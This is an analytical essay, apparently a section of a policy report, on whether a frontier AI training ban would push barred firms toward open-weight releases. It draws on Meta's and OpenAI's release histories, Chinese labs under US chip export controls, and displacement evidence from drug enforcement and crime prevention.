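A ceiling might raise the value of outside help in Habibi's trade-off, making publishing more worthwhile than it is today. A firm that can't use more computation can improve its models only through better data and methods, and outside developers can contribute to both. The Scher agreement would reduce this benefit by restricting research into better algorithms, whereas the Intelsat draft would let firms below its much higher limit use any improvements outsiders found.

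The ceiling would also remove a reason to invest. A company that trails its competitors today may publish weights to build a following while it catches up, but a barred firm can't catch up. Its investors would have to accept a permanently second-rate general model unless they expected the ban to end. If they did, open releases could be a fairly cheap way for the firm to keep its research team and users in the meantime. A temporary ban might therefore push firms toward open releases more than a permanent one would, even though both block the same training.

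### What Meta and OpenAI have published

Meta changed its policy on publishing weights twice within a year, without any ban. It made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025. In April 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* announced a new family of models that people could use in Meta's applications or through an API but couldn't download. By August, Meta was publishing weights again, starting with a 30-billion-parameter model (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). In early September it released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish the weights.

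Six weeks later, Meta released a much larger open model. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them used for each token, and a licence that lets many developers use it for free. By the usual rule of thumb, counting only those 42 billion, Meta would have needed about 4,000 trillion tokens of training data to reach the Intelsat limit of 10^27 FLOP. If barred, Meta could almost certainly still train and publish such a model lawfully under that plan. The 10^24 limit would constrain it, since a model of this size would reach that limit after about 4 trillion tokens.

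Meta's decisions over the year fit the theory only about half the time. A company with its own applications and stronger competitors should lean towards openness, as Meta did in October. But Meta also met both conditions in April, when it kept Muse Spark closed.

OpenAI's record is steadier. In August 2025 it published gpt-oss in two sizes, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. It kept its most valuable intellectual property closed, according to Goldman's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025). A year later, IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：担心人工智能会被少数强势主体掌控* (2026) still cited those two models as OpenAI's open-weight releases. In early November 2026, the newest entries on OpenAI's list of releases were hosted products.

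OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in 2025 is not a reliable sign of what it would do under a ban. OpenAI could give away a mid-sized model then because customers who wanted its best one still had to pay. Under a strict limit, a model of that size might be the best it could legally train. Publishing it would then mean giving away the main product, so OpenAI might become less open than before. A higher limit would leave room for a paid model above the free one, and OpenAI could continue its current practice more or less unchanged.

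An estimate of the displacement rate should count most of Meta's releases as part of the baseline. If Meta would publish its large models anyway, a ban can add little to that work except more staff or a faster schedule. OpenAI and Anthropic could shift more effort into open models, but they also have more reason to look for paying customers first.

### Who would pay, and where the researchers would go

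Money for open models is already available without a ban. 吕 reports that in March 2026 Nvidia announced plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, including computing infrastructure, researchers and a developer community built around its hardware. That averages $5.2 billion a year, which is far less than the $60–65 billion in AI capital spending that Foster cites for Meta, but enough to support a sizeable research organisation. Only spending that Nvidia added because barred firms had left a gap in the market would count as displacement.

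Evidence about researchers is more indirect. Habibi combined publication records with data from the code-sharing site GitHub, and found that research activity among language-model specialists rose significantly after Meta released the first LLaMA model. Researchers evidently take up a strong open model quickly, but this doesn't show where they would go if their employer had to stop frontier work. Many would have offers from the joint project, application companies or firms in other industries. Governments could also pay some of them to stay in approved work, as they once did with grants for weapons scientists.

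A barred lab might close without publishing any models, but its former researchers could still add to the supply of open-weight models by joining Nvidia or Meta.

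## Chinese AI labs under US chip export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. Over the next four years, Chinese companies became the main source of strong open-weight models. This is the closest case to a test of the displacement argument, because these developers had skilled staff and big ambitions, couldn't get frontier-scale computing, and gave away much of what they built. These facts don't prove that the controls caused the openness. The controls also differ from a training ban because they limit which chips a lab can buy but let it train whatever it can on the chips it has.

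### From the first controls to Kimi K3

The 2022 rules covered the most powerful chips for training language models and the equipment for making those chips. OpenAI launched ChatGPT a month later, so Chinese developers faced a hardware shortage and a technical surprise at almost the same time, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) recount in *Beyond DeepSeek*. Many labs started by building on Meta's Llama. The US government tightened the controls in October 2023.

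In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in steps before answering. According to *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia's H800, a chip that was less capable than the H100 and complied with the original export rules. Investors had not expected such a model from a Chinese lab, and Nvidia suffered the biggest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history.

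Chinese licences also became more permissive. As Meinhardt and colleagues note, DeepSeek limited large-scale commercial use of V3 in December 2024 but let people use, modify and redistribute R1 with almost no conditions. Alibaba made a similar change with Qwen3 in April 2025, after restricting some versions of Qwen 2.5 to research use. By December 2025, 22 open models from five Chinese labs ranked above gpt-oss-120B, the best American open model, on a popular leaderboard.

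Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, and within a day it became the first Chinese model to top a leaderboard for frontend coding, replacing Anthropic's Fable 5, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Moonshot uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day early. Dean W. Ball, who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed an open release of such a capable model, as Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*.

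Downloads give a rough idea of how widely these models have spread. From August 2024 to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face and American developers for 15.8%. Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models in September 2025. Kotasthane and colleagues cite a study of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, which found that Chinese open models' share of traffic rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later. None of these figures measures how many people run a model on their own machines, and one user can download the same file many times.

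### How large the computing gap is

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% as much computing power as the United States, which put it two years behind. The reported gap in spending is smaller. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that the four largest American spenders put at least $350 billion into AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's main cloud companies spent less than $40 billion. Bank of America estimates Chinese spending at $98 billion, which would narrow the ratio from about nine to one to less than four to one.

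Luong also compares the largest training runs of 2025. The American company xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, roughly 33 times the 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP that Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max.

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to a US House committee that Chinese labs, especially start-ups, also have far less capital than their American competitors. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Even with free trade in chips, most Chinese labs would probably have trained smaller models than OpenAI did.

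### How scarce chips could lead to open weights

A lab needs chips both to train models and to serve customers, and serving takes more chips as the number of users grows. A lab that publishes its weights can leave much of the serving to other companies. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) mentions this as one of the attractions of open release for Chinese start-ups, which struggle to meet demand and train their next models on the same limited supply of chips. Moonshot, and later Alibaba, began asking outside companies that host their models for a share of the revenue. If the hosts pay, a lab can earn money when its models run on chips it couldn't buy itself.

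Openness might also help a lab improve its models. Cheung and Wang argue that China makes up for scarce hardware by letting developers around the world work on its software. Yanjun Wu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences similarly described DeepSeek's approach as partly "compensating hardware with software". Zheng Xiaolong, at the same academy, wrote that China's open-source community drew on a global innovation network while making the country more self-reliant in technology.

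Some of this help comes from competing labs. DeepSeek published a method called sparse attention, which reduces the computation and memory a model needs for long texts. Chan notes that Zhipu and others have adopted it. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese start-up 01.AI, compares the labs to a study group and says they share because they can't win with closed models.

Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, said in an August 2025 interview that publishing weights did not help improve the base model, though it could bring in customers, such as a start-up that wanted to build a legal assistant on Kimi K2. This makes it less likely that volunteers' work is making up for the chips Chinese labs cannot buy. Labs may still save computation by reading each other's papers, but they could do that without publishing their weights.

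Open weights benefit domestic chipmakers more clearly. Developers have long preferred Nvidia's chips partly because of CUDA, the software layer that most AI programs rely on. If a popular model's weights are public, Huawei or another chipmaker can adapt its software to run the model well without an arrangement with the lab. Liang says Chinese products are rapidly eroding Nvidia's advantage, although it still takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Chan reports that domestic suppliers had 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90% before 2023. Most of that shift would presumably have happened with closed models too, because the controls blocked Nvidia's best products. The benefit also goes mainly to chipmakers, so it explains the government's support for open models better than a lab's decision to publish one.

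In March 2024, when Kimi was still closed, Yang said that it would very likely be irrational for a company with a leading model to publish it, and that laggards were more likely to publish theirs. If the controls kept Chinese labs behind, that alone made publishing more attractive. This fits Habibi's finding that developers publish less often when they have a large lead over the best open model. But Chinese labs were already behind when ChatGPT appeared, when the controls were only a month old.

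### Firms that chose differently

The record of seven large developers, drawn mostly from Cheung and Wang, Webster, and Meinhardt and colleagues, does not neatly fit the idea that scarce chips were the main reason for releasing open-weight models. If they were, firms under the same controls should have made similar release decisions, and firms with plenty of chips should have made different ones.

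| Developer | Under the controls? | Release of its main models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Yes | Open, including V3, R1 and V4 |
| Moonshot | Yes | Closed in early 2024, open from Kimi K2 in July 2025 |
| Zhipu | Yes | Closed flagship in 2024, open after R1 |
| Baidu | Yes | Closed until June 2025, then open for some flagships |
| Alibaba | Yes | Mostly open, but Qwen 3 Max and the best Qwen 3.6 closed |
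| ByteDance | Yes | Doubao closed |
| Meta | No | Llama open, then a closed model, then open ones again |

ByteDance and Meta show that the export controls were neither sufficient nor necessary for a firm to release open-weight models. The controls could still have made such releases more likely.

A bigger problem is that Zhipu and Baidu changed course in 2025, more than two years after the controls began. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), said that R1 convinced the company's leaders that a company could become famous for an open model and still earn money from its API. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's most prominent advocates of closed models before the company published Ernie 4.5. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the reversal to competitive pressure from successful open models.

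Whether the controls encouraged Chinese labs to release open-weight models therefore depends largely on why DeepSeek published R1. In a 2024 interview, Liang said that closed models gave a company only a temporary advantage, that open source was "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one", and that it earned DeepSeek respect. Those reasons would apply however many chips a lab had. But if the controls did influence DeepSeek, they also influenced Zhipu and Baidu indirectly, and a comparison between Chinese firms would miss most of the controls' effect.

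Li also said that Zhipu had to be open to enter the American market at all, because "people just don't accept your API". Foreign customers who worry about sending data to a Chinese server can run open weights on a server in their own country. Zhipu would have had this problem even if it could buy as many Nvidia chips as it wanted.

Kotasthane and colleagues go further and call the shortage explanation a myth. Alibaba has the most cloud infrastructure in China and publishes more models than anyone else, while smaller companies with fewer chips often began by trying to charge for closed models. Kotasthane and colleagues also cite reports that Chinese cloud companies had more capacity for running models than they could use.

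Both points are weaker than they look. Alibaba publishes the most models, but it has twice kept its best one closed. Webster thinks it did so with Qwen 3.6 because it has the infrastructure to serve users itself and wants to sell them other cloud services. If the shortage explanation is right, this is roughly how a company with plenty of chips would behave. However, Alibaba then published the weights of its top Qwen 3.8 model. Kotasthane and colleagues also report that cloud companies were under pressure to raise their prices, which would be surprising if there were a lot of spare capacity. Some data centres could be idle because they have the wrong chips or are in the wrong place, while start-ups still can't get enough good chips.

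Alibaba's managers seem to have been thinking mainly about revenue. In January 2026, Chinese media reported that the company's engineers wanted to publish everything, while managers gave more weight to API income. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has said that open models pay off by increasing demand for computing, which Alibaba sells. Nvidia has the same motive in the United States, without pressure from export controls.

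Luong calls it an open question whether China's approach reflects preference or necessity, but Kotasthane and colleagues quote a firmer line from the same paper, which describes the approach as a coherent doctrine and not a second-best response to the controls. The controls probably encouraged Chinese labs to release open models, mainly by keeping the labs behind and short of chips for serving customers, but foreign distrust and the example of R1 probably mattered at least as much. The Chinese government had endorsed open source in its national AI plan of 2017, five years before the controls. Most statements linking openness to scarce computing date from after R1, when open models had already succeeded and officials had good reason to present them as a strategy.

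### Tighter limits and fewer models

A severe chip shortage leaves a lab with less to publish, even if it also makes the lab more willing to do so. Chan concludes that the controls slowed Chinese AI in the near term, although labs stayed close behind the leaders through means including more efficient models, smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation. In July 2026, for example, the White House's science and technology director accused Moonshot of using advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand, probably to train its models.

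The open releases of 2025 and 2026 therefore came from labs that were only partly cut off from chips. Those releases can't show what the labs would have published if the controls had worked as intended.

The number of labs may also fall. Chinese developers had registered 820 language models with the authorities by early 2026, but the market was already consolidating around a few large companies. Kotasthane and colleagues argue that American controls speed up this consolidation. Labs that have to use domestic chips pay more for each training run, so those with the least money give up first. In terms of the displacement formula, the controls may have raised the share of effort going into open models while reducing total effort.

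### Beijing's limits on its own labs

The Chinese government may restrict open releases before the United States does. In early July 2026, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The options included barring public release. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that regulators were asking whether foreigners should still be able to download Chinese weights freely.

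Between those two reports, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. He also called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under control. Webster takes the speech as a sign that Beijing wants both openness and security and hasn't yet decided how to balance them.

Chinese scholars have suggested ways to divide models into tiers. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposes that developers of basic open-source technology would only have to file paperwork. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would generally not publish core technology that affects national security. Huang Li wants a list of models that nobody may publish, such as those whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

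The government took a milder first formal step on 16 October 2026, when it published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that exports of 14 would be prohibited and exports of the other 26 restricted. The prohibited group includes the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. A question-and-answer text from the Commerce Ministry, 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), also lists AI-driven generation of malicious code as prohibited and AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities as restricted.

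How the draft treats a restricted model depends on how it reaches foreign users:

| Way of reaching foreign users | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software | Outside the controls |
| Light versions that run on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence, with approval almost on filing |
| Technology already public through open source or papers | Outside the controls |
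| Installation on the company's own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Other installation abroad | Needs a licence |

An automatic licence should be little more than a formality, so the draft would not stop most open releases. But nothing in the ministry's text suggests that automatic licences would cover prohibited technology, and it is unclear how officials would classify a general model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities. The draft also gives hosted access a small advantage, because a company could sell access to a restricted model abroad without a licence but would need one to publish its weights. Officials could later slow open releases by making the licence harder to get.

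A temporary registration rule took effect the same day. Companies must decide for themselves whether a technology is on the draft list and, if so, register before exporting it. By 22 October, DeepSeek and the start-up MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Zhipu's latest weights were also available to download by then. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

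In August, Kotasthane and colleagues predicted that Beijing would probably begin gradually restricting open-weight releases in late 2028, perhaps with a six-month delay between selling access to a model and publishing its weights. They reasoned that Beijing could not easily coordinate hundreds of labs but could coordinate five or so. If they are right that American controls are driving smaller labs out, those controls may eventually make it easier for China to keep its best models closed.

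Several things may explain why Beijing hasn't gone further. Government offices, banks and the military can run open models offline, without a foreign supplier that might cut them off. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that few people have the computing power to use the largest models in a way that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has that power, already has better models. Webster says Chinese models trail American ones by about six months, so officials may expect the Americans to encounter new dangers first, leaving China time to block a release.

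### How far the case applies to a training ban

Chip export controls and the proposed limits on training allow different amounts of computation. Qwen3-Max was trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 15 times the 10^24 FLOP that the Scher agreement or MAGIC's suggested limit would allow. That is about one sixty-seventh of the amount at which outsiders would need permission under the Intelsat draft. Chinese labs have therefore worked under limits looser than the strictest proposals and, in terms of computation, tighter than the most permissive one. Their record is weak evidence of whether a lab held to 10^24 FLOP would find it worthwhile to publish models.

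Of the Chinese labs' motives for releasing open weights, being behind applies best to barred firms. A barred firm would trail the joint project as Moonshot trailed OpenAI in 2024, and by Yang's reasoning it would have less to lose by publishing. If one barred firm released a popular open-weight model and prospered, others that had planned to sell closed models might follow within months, as Zhipu and Baidu did after R1. An estimate made in the first year of a ban could therefore greatly understate how many firms would switch to open weights.

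The chip shortage is less relevant to barred American firms. Export controls reduce the supply of hardware, whereas a training ban mainly limits how firms may use it. A barred American company could still own huge data centres and use them to serve customers once its frontier training stopped. It would therefore have less need than a Chinese start-up to let other companies host its models, and many foreign customers already trust its API. Both give it more reason to keep its weights private. Its advantage in hosting capacity would shrink if the joint project rented most of the company's chips.

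The Intelsat plan offers frontier chips only to members, so firms in countries outside the project could face a shortage much like the one Chinese labs face now. China isn't a founding member, and for its labs the plan could amount to the current controls plus a limit on training. The way Chinese labs have responded to export controls is a better guide to how firms outside the project would respond than to how OpenAI or Anthropic would.

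Chinese labs could also still aim for the frontier. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek wanted to reach it rather than make a quick profit, and no law stopped Moonshot from training a model that could beat Anthropic's best at one kind of coding. Investors could hope that a lab that gave its models away would one day lead the market. A permanent ban would remove that hope for investors in a barred firm.

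Chinese labs also had help from the state. Provincial governments have offered vouchers for 20–50% of the cost of training compute, and some have promised cloud companies electricity discounts of up to 50%. DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct support before it became famous, so subsidies can't explain R1, but they make it easier for other labs to keep releasing models that earn little. Governments in the joint project would have little reason to subsidise a rival to their own models, but a government outside it might have good reason to, especially if, like China's, it saw open models as a way to win influence in countries that couldn't train their own.

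## Displacement in drug enforcement and crime prevention

Governments have tried for decades to cut the supply of illegal drugs, and researchers have measured how producers responded. The evidence is mixed on the balloon effect, which critics of these efforts often cite and in which production suppressed in one place moves elsewhere while the total stays the same. Research on ordinary crime mostly points against displacement on that scale. If a training ban did produce a balloon effect, almost all the effort it stopped would reappear in another form.

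### Coca in the Andes

The standard example of displacement is coca, the plant used to make cocaine, which grows mainly in Peru, Bolivia and Colombia. The table gives the cultivated area in hectares. The figures up to 2000 come from *Cultivation of Coca Bush in Hectares*, by the United Nations Information Service (UNIS) Vienna, and the later ones from the *World Drug Report 2014*, by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC).

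| Year | Peru | Bolivia | Colombia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 121,300 | 50,300 | 40,100 | 211,700 |
| 1995 | 115,300 | 48,600 | 50,900 | 214,800 |
| 2000 | 43,400 | 14,600 | 163,300 | 221,300 |
| 2004 | 50,300 | 27,700 | 80,000 | 158,000 |
| 2008 | 56,100 | 30,500 | 81,000 | 167,600 |
| 2012 | 60,400 | 25,300 | 48,000 | 133,700 |

Coca cultivation in the late 1990s fit the balloon metaphor closely. Between 1995 and 2000, it fell by 105,900 hectares in Peru and Bolivia combined and rose by 112,400 in Colombia, so the total rose slightly.

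The next twelve years don't fit it nearly as well. Colombia lost 115,300 hectares of coca between 2000 and 2012, but Peru and Bolivia together gained only 27,700, about 24% of the loss, and the three-country total fell by 40%. *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell 2015) cites earlier accounts in which eradication in Colombia pushed coca back to Peru and Bolivia and left the total unchanged. The UN figures are consistent with a shift in that direction, but a much smaller one than those accounts describe.

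Cultivation then grew in both of the largest producers, Colombia and Peru. UNODC's *Trends in coca cultivation and cocaine manufacture* puts the world total at a record 385,100 hectares in 2024, almost three times the 2014 level. Colombia had 261,000 of them, according to the Colombian research institute Indepaz (2026), and Peru had 89,755, according to an official count in The Brussels Times' *Peru*. Displacement from one country to the other can't explain growth in both, so something else, such as growing demand, must explain much of the increase. Some of Colombia's growth in the 1990s might also have happened without any pressure on Peru and Bolivia. Open-weight releases after a ban pose the same problem, because firms would have made some of them anyway.

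The area planted with coca also doesn't closely track the amount of cocaine. Drug Policy Facts' *Total Worldwide Coca Cultivation And Production* quotes UN estimates that the total area stayed about the same in 2020, as cultivation fell in Colombia and rose in Peru and Bolivia. Potential cocaine output still rose by 11% overall, and by 8% in Colombia despite the smaller area. A limit on computation has a similar weakness, because training methods keep improving and developers can train better models with the same amount of computation.

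Afghanistan's opium ban is a counterexample to displacement. UNODC's *Illicit crop cultivation* reports that farmers worldwide grew 113,800 hectares of opium poppy in 2025, 63% less than in 2022, the last year before Afghanistan enforced the ban. After three years, growers in Myanmar and Mexico, the other main producers, had not come close to replacing the lost crop.

### Trafficking routes in Mexico

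National totals can't show which changes a crackdown caused. To estimate its effects, Dell compares Mexican towns where the National Action Party (PAN) barely won mayoral elections from 2007 to 2010 with towns where it barely lost. The PAN led the country's campaign against drug trafficking, and its mayors tended to support the crackdown. Towns that elect a PAN mayor by a wide margin probably differ from other towns in many ways, but chance plays a large part in very close elections, so the comparison is fairly close to an experiment.

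To find out where the drugs went, Dell built a model of Mexico's road network. In the simplest version, traffickers take the shortest route from each producing area to the US border while avoiding towns where a PAN mayor has just won a close race. Each new mayor changes the predicted routes. When a town acquired a predicted route, the value of the drugs authorities seized there rose by 18%. This is good evidence that traffic moved, because Dell did not use changes in seizures to predict the routes.

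The 18% does not measure displacement, because Dell declined to estimate how much of the blocked traffic moved and how much stopped. That calculation would have needed doubtful assumptions about cultivation and seizures. According to InSight Crime's summary of an essay by the drug-policy researcher Peter Reuter, he thinks the balloon metaphor also oversimplifies the spread of trafficking into Central America. Criminal groups expanded there, but Mexico remained the main gateway for cocaine entering the United States.

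Local violence was a worse side effect than displacement. In towns with a new PAN mayor, drug-related homicides rose by 27 to 33 per 100,000 residents a year, mostly because rival traffickers fought over territory after the crackdown weakened the group in control. Violence also rose along the alternative routes, but usually by much less.

### Precursor chemicals

The closest parallel to controlling AI chips is controlling drug precursors, the chemicals that become part of the finished drug. Methamphetamine makers have long relied on ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also used in cold medicines. Cooking the drug is fairly simple, but producing these ingredients takes a large industrial plant. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* reports that only nine factories in the world made them. Advanced chips also come from a handful of manufacturers, so in both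 cases a government can restrict an input that its targets can't easily make themselves.

In 1995, US authorities cut off much of the ephedrine supply. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines fell by half, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%. But the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen months. Harold Pollack, a public health researcher, concludes in *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* that suppliers had too many ways to find new manufacturing processes.

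US lawmakers then spent years catching up with those suppliers. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes how a 1988 law regulated ephedrine powder but not processed forms, so producers switched to tablets. Later laws covered tablets and lowered the amount a customer could buy, but exempted blister packs, and small labs began buying ordinary cold medicine. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, could open a similar gap in a limit on AI training.

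Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of cold medicine. Because they acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare states that already had a law with states that didn't yet. The laws cut the number of methamphetamine labs by 36% and domestic production by about 25%, but the researchers found no change in price or use. They attribute this to users buying methamphetamine made elsewhere, particularly in Mexico.

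A later study by Freylejer and Orr found that the controls more than doubled domestic production costs, but that extra Mexican imports cancelled 62–83% of the effect on prices, as reported in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025). That percentage is probably the closest the drug evidence comes to a displacement rate, although it is based on prices instead of quantities. Freylejer and Orr still found that prices rose by at least 30%, whereas Dobkin and colleagues found no increase, so the size of the remaining effect is disputed.

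Giommoni and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of 37 measures against drug precursors and judged 14 effective. The effective ones generally removed an ingredient that producers needed and could not quickly replace. Others failed because they covered chemicals that hardly anyone used, affected only small labs, or left producers another source. In the Czech Republic, for example, stricter rules seem to have shifted the trade to organised groups that bought ingredients in neighbouring countries.

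Controls on cocaine chemicals had longer-lasting effects. A 1989 US law restricted potassium permanganate, which cocaine producers use in processing, and reduced supply for one or two years. Producers had a close substitute, sodium permanganate, until the United States regulated that too in 2006. Cocaine prices then doubled, and the number of Americans who reported using the drug in the past year fell by 32%. Neither figure had recovered much when the studies ended, at least five years later. Giommoni and colleagues think methamphetamine producers adapt faster because they can move their labs and switch chemicals more easily. They also want researchers to check whether the 2006 rule had similar effects in other countries, since South American cocaine reaches users worldwide.

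In most of these cases, producers kept making the same drug with different ingredients or in a different place. That is evasion or relocation, whereas the worry about a training ban is that a barred firm will lawfully make something else. Users switching drugs would be a closer parallel, and the review concludes that there is no evidence of it. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the review's own results for the 1995 crackdown include a rise in marijuana arrests and a small rise in hospital admissions for alcohol. In any case, users' behavior is weak evidence of whether a producer would change products.

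One case does involve producers making a weaker product. Ephedrine yields the most potent form of methamphetamine, while another precursor, P2P, is associated with less potent types. In *Mexico's precursor chemical controls*, Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues examined whether Mexican restrictions on ephedrine had shifted the American supply towards the weaker types. According to Giommoni and colleagues, seizures of the potent form in the United States fell by 62% after Mexico tightened its rules in 2005, then partly recovered in 2006.

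Midgette and Reuter (2024) link the later rise in American methamphetamine deaths to more potent and cheaper supplies from large operations in Mexico. Producers have since changed ingredients again. UNODC's *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories* reports growing use of P2P chemicals until 2021, then a return to ephedrine in some countries after new international controls on some of those chemicals. Someone who measured displacement soon after the Mexican restrictions would have seen a weaker substitute and missed the later increase in potency.

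Controls on chips would take effect more slowly than controls on drug precursors, but they would last longer. A drug producer uses up ephedrine with every batch, so a shortage disrupts production almost immediately. Chips keep working for years, and a barred firm would already own many, so cutting off new supplies would do little at first. But a lab that runs out of chips can't find a substitute in four months. Huawei's chips still trailed Nvidia's more than three years after the first US export controls.

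### Crime that doesn't move

Criminologists have looked for displacement in situational crime prevention, which tries to make offences harder to commit in a particular place, for example with better locks, fences or street lighting. The obvious objection is that burglars will just go to the next street.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of such projects, which contained 574 observations of what happened to crime in other places or to other types of crime. They found displacement in 26% of the observations. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, they found diffusion of benefits, a fall in crime beyond the project's target, in 27%, which leaves nearly half with neither.

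These percentages measure how often displacement occurred, not how much crime moved. A project that pushed one burglary into the next street and a project that pushed a hundred there could each count as a single observation. Better evidence on the amount comes from 13 studies that allowed a comparison with the project's overall results. When crime moved in those cases, the increase elsewhere tended to be smaller than the reduction at the original site.

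Later research has generally reached similar conclusions. The European Crime Prevention Network's overview, *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), finds that displacement happens but that offenders giving up and diffusion of benefits frequently outweigh it. Much crime depends on an easy opportunity, such as an industrial estate that empties at night, and many offenders won't look for another target if that one becomes difficult. Evaluators usually look for displacement in nearby areas, though, so they could miss offenders who travel farther or take up a different kind of crime.

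A training ban might have its own diffusion of benefits, such as less spillover to open models. Investors might also avoid funding permitted work just below the limit if they expected governments to lower it. Neither effect would appear in a count of what barred firms did with their staff.

The drug and crime findings probably differ because drugs have paying customers. If a drug lab closes, its customers still want the product, and another supplier can earn their money. Other suppliers can therefore replace nearly all of the lost supply, even if everyone the police target quits. Burglary has no such customers, so nobody is waiting to pay a new burglar when one gives up.

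### The conditions for large displacement

The evidence suggests that displacement is largest when customers keep buying at higher prices, production is cheap and easy to move, many others can enter the trade, and enforcement is weak wherever the activity goes. A barred AI firm meets these conditions only in part, and how far it meets them depends heavily on whether the activity is frontier training or publishing smaller models.

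**Demand.** Cocaine users cut back only moderately when prices rise. Dell cites an elasticity of demand of about −0.5, so a 10% price increase reduces consumption by roughly 5%. Prices are also hard to raise. Aziani (2026), in an essay on Reuter's work, explains that costs early in the supply chain are small compared with the retail markup, so raising them barely changes what users pay.

Demand for capable AI would also continue after a ban, but a joint project could meet much of it by selling hosted access. The remaining demand would come from people who need privacy, don't trust the project or want to avoid its monitoring. That last group might be small but still account for much of the misuse. However, people who download free weights usually pay the developer nothing, so their demand won't attract new suppliers the way drug users' money does, unless a company such as Nvidia covers the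 cost for its own reasons.

Frontier training is hard to relocate because it needs thousands of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, in buildings that are hard to hide and slow to replace. A methamphetamine lab, by contrast, can move in a day. Switching to smaller models would be much easier. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would occupy about 1,500 H100s for a month. A barred frontier lab would probably own many times that number and could use them in place.

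**Entrants.** Few companies can train frontier models, so inspectors would have a short list to watch. Many more could train a model below the limit, especially if the limit were as high as the Intelsat draft's. The number of entrants also matters less than in the drug trade, because replacing a lost coca crop takes many farmers, while a single lab can publish a model for the whole world.

Methamphetamine production moved to places with weaker controls. A barred firm might not have to move, because the Intelsat draft would not restrict models below the limit. The Scher agreement would restrict the firm much more.

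A large AI company has known offices, shareholders and lawful income, which it could lose by training in secret. That makes evasion less attractive to it than to a drug trafficker. It would also limit relocation if most of the company's investors and customers were in countries that had joined the agreement. But it doesn't discourage the company from publishing models that the law allows. The main restraint on that is that paid products earn more. Coca growers seldom have such a good alternative. Colombia's government offered them programmes to replace coca with other crops, but Indepaz reports that coca cultivation still grew by 8,000 hectares in 2024, though more slowly than before.

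Extrapolating from drug markets would therefore probably overestimate how much frontier training would relocate or continue in secret. Drug markets are a much weaker guide to how much effort would go into lawful open-weight models, because that effort depends more on profits than on escaping the police.

The comparison with drugs is too reassuring in one respect, because model weights can be copied without limit. A dose of a drug can be used only once, so if a crackdown removes 100 kilograms of cocaine and 10 kilograms reappear, users still have 90 kilograms less. But if nine of ten barred firms decide not to publish a strong model and the tenth publishes one, everyone with suitable hardware can use it. A low displacement rate could therefore cause nearly as much misuse as a high one, if the first release could do something existing models couldn't.

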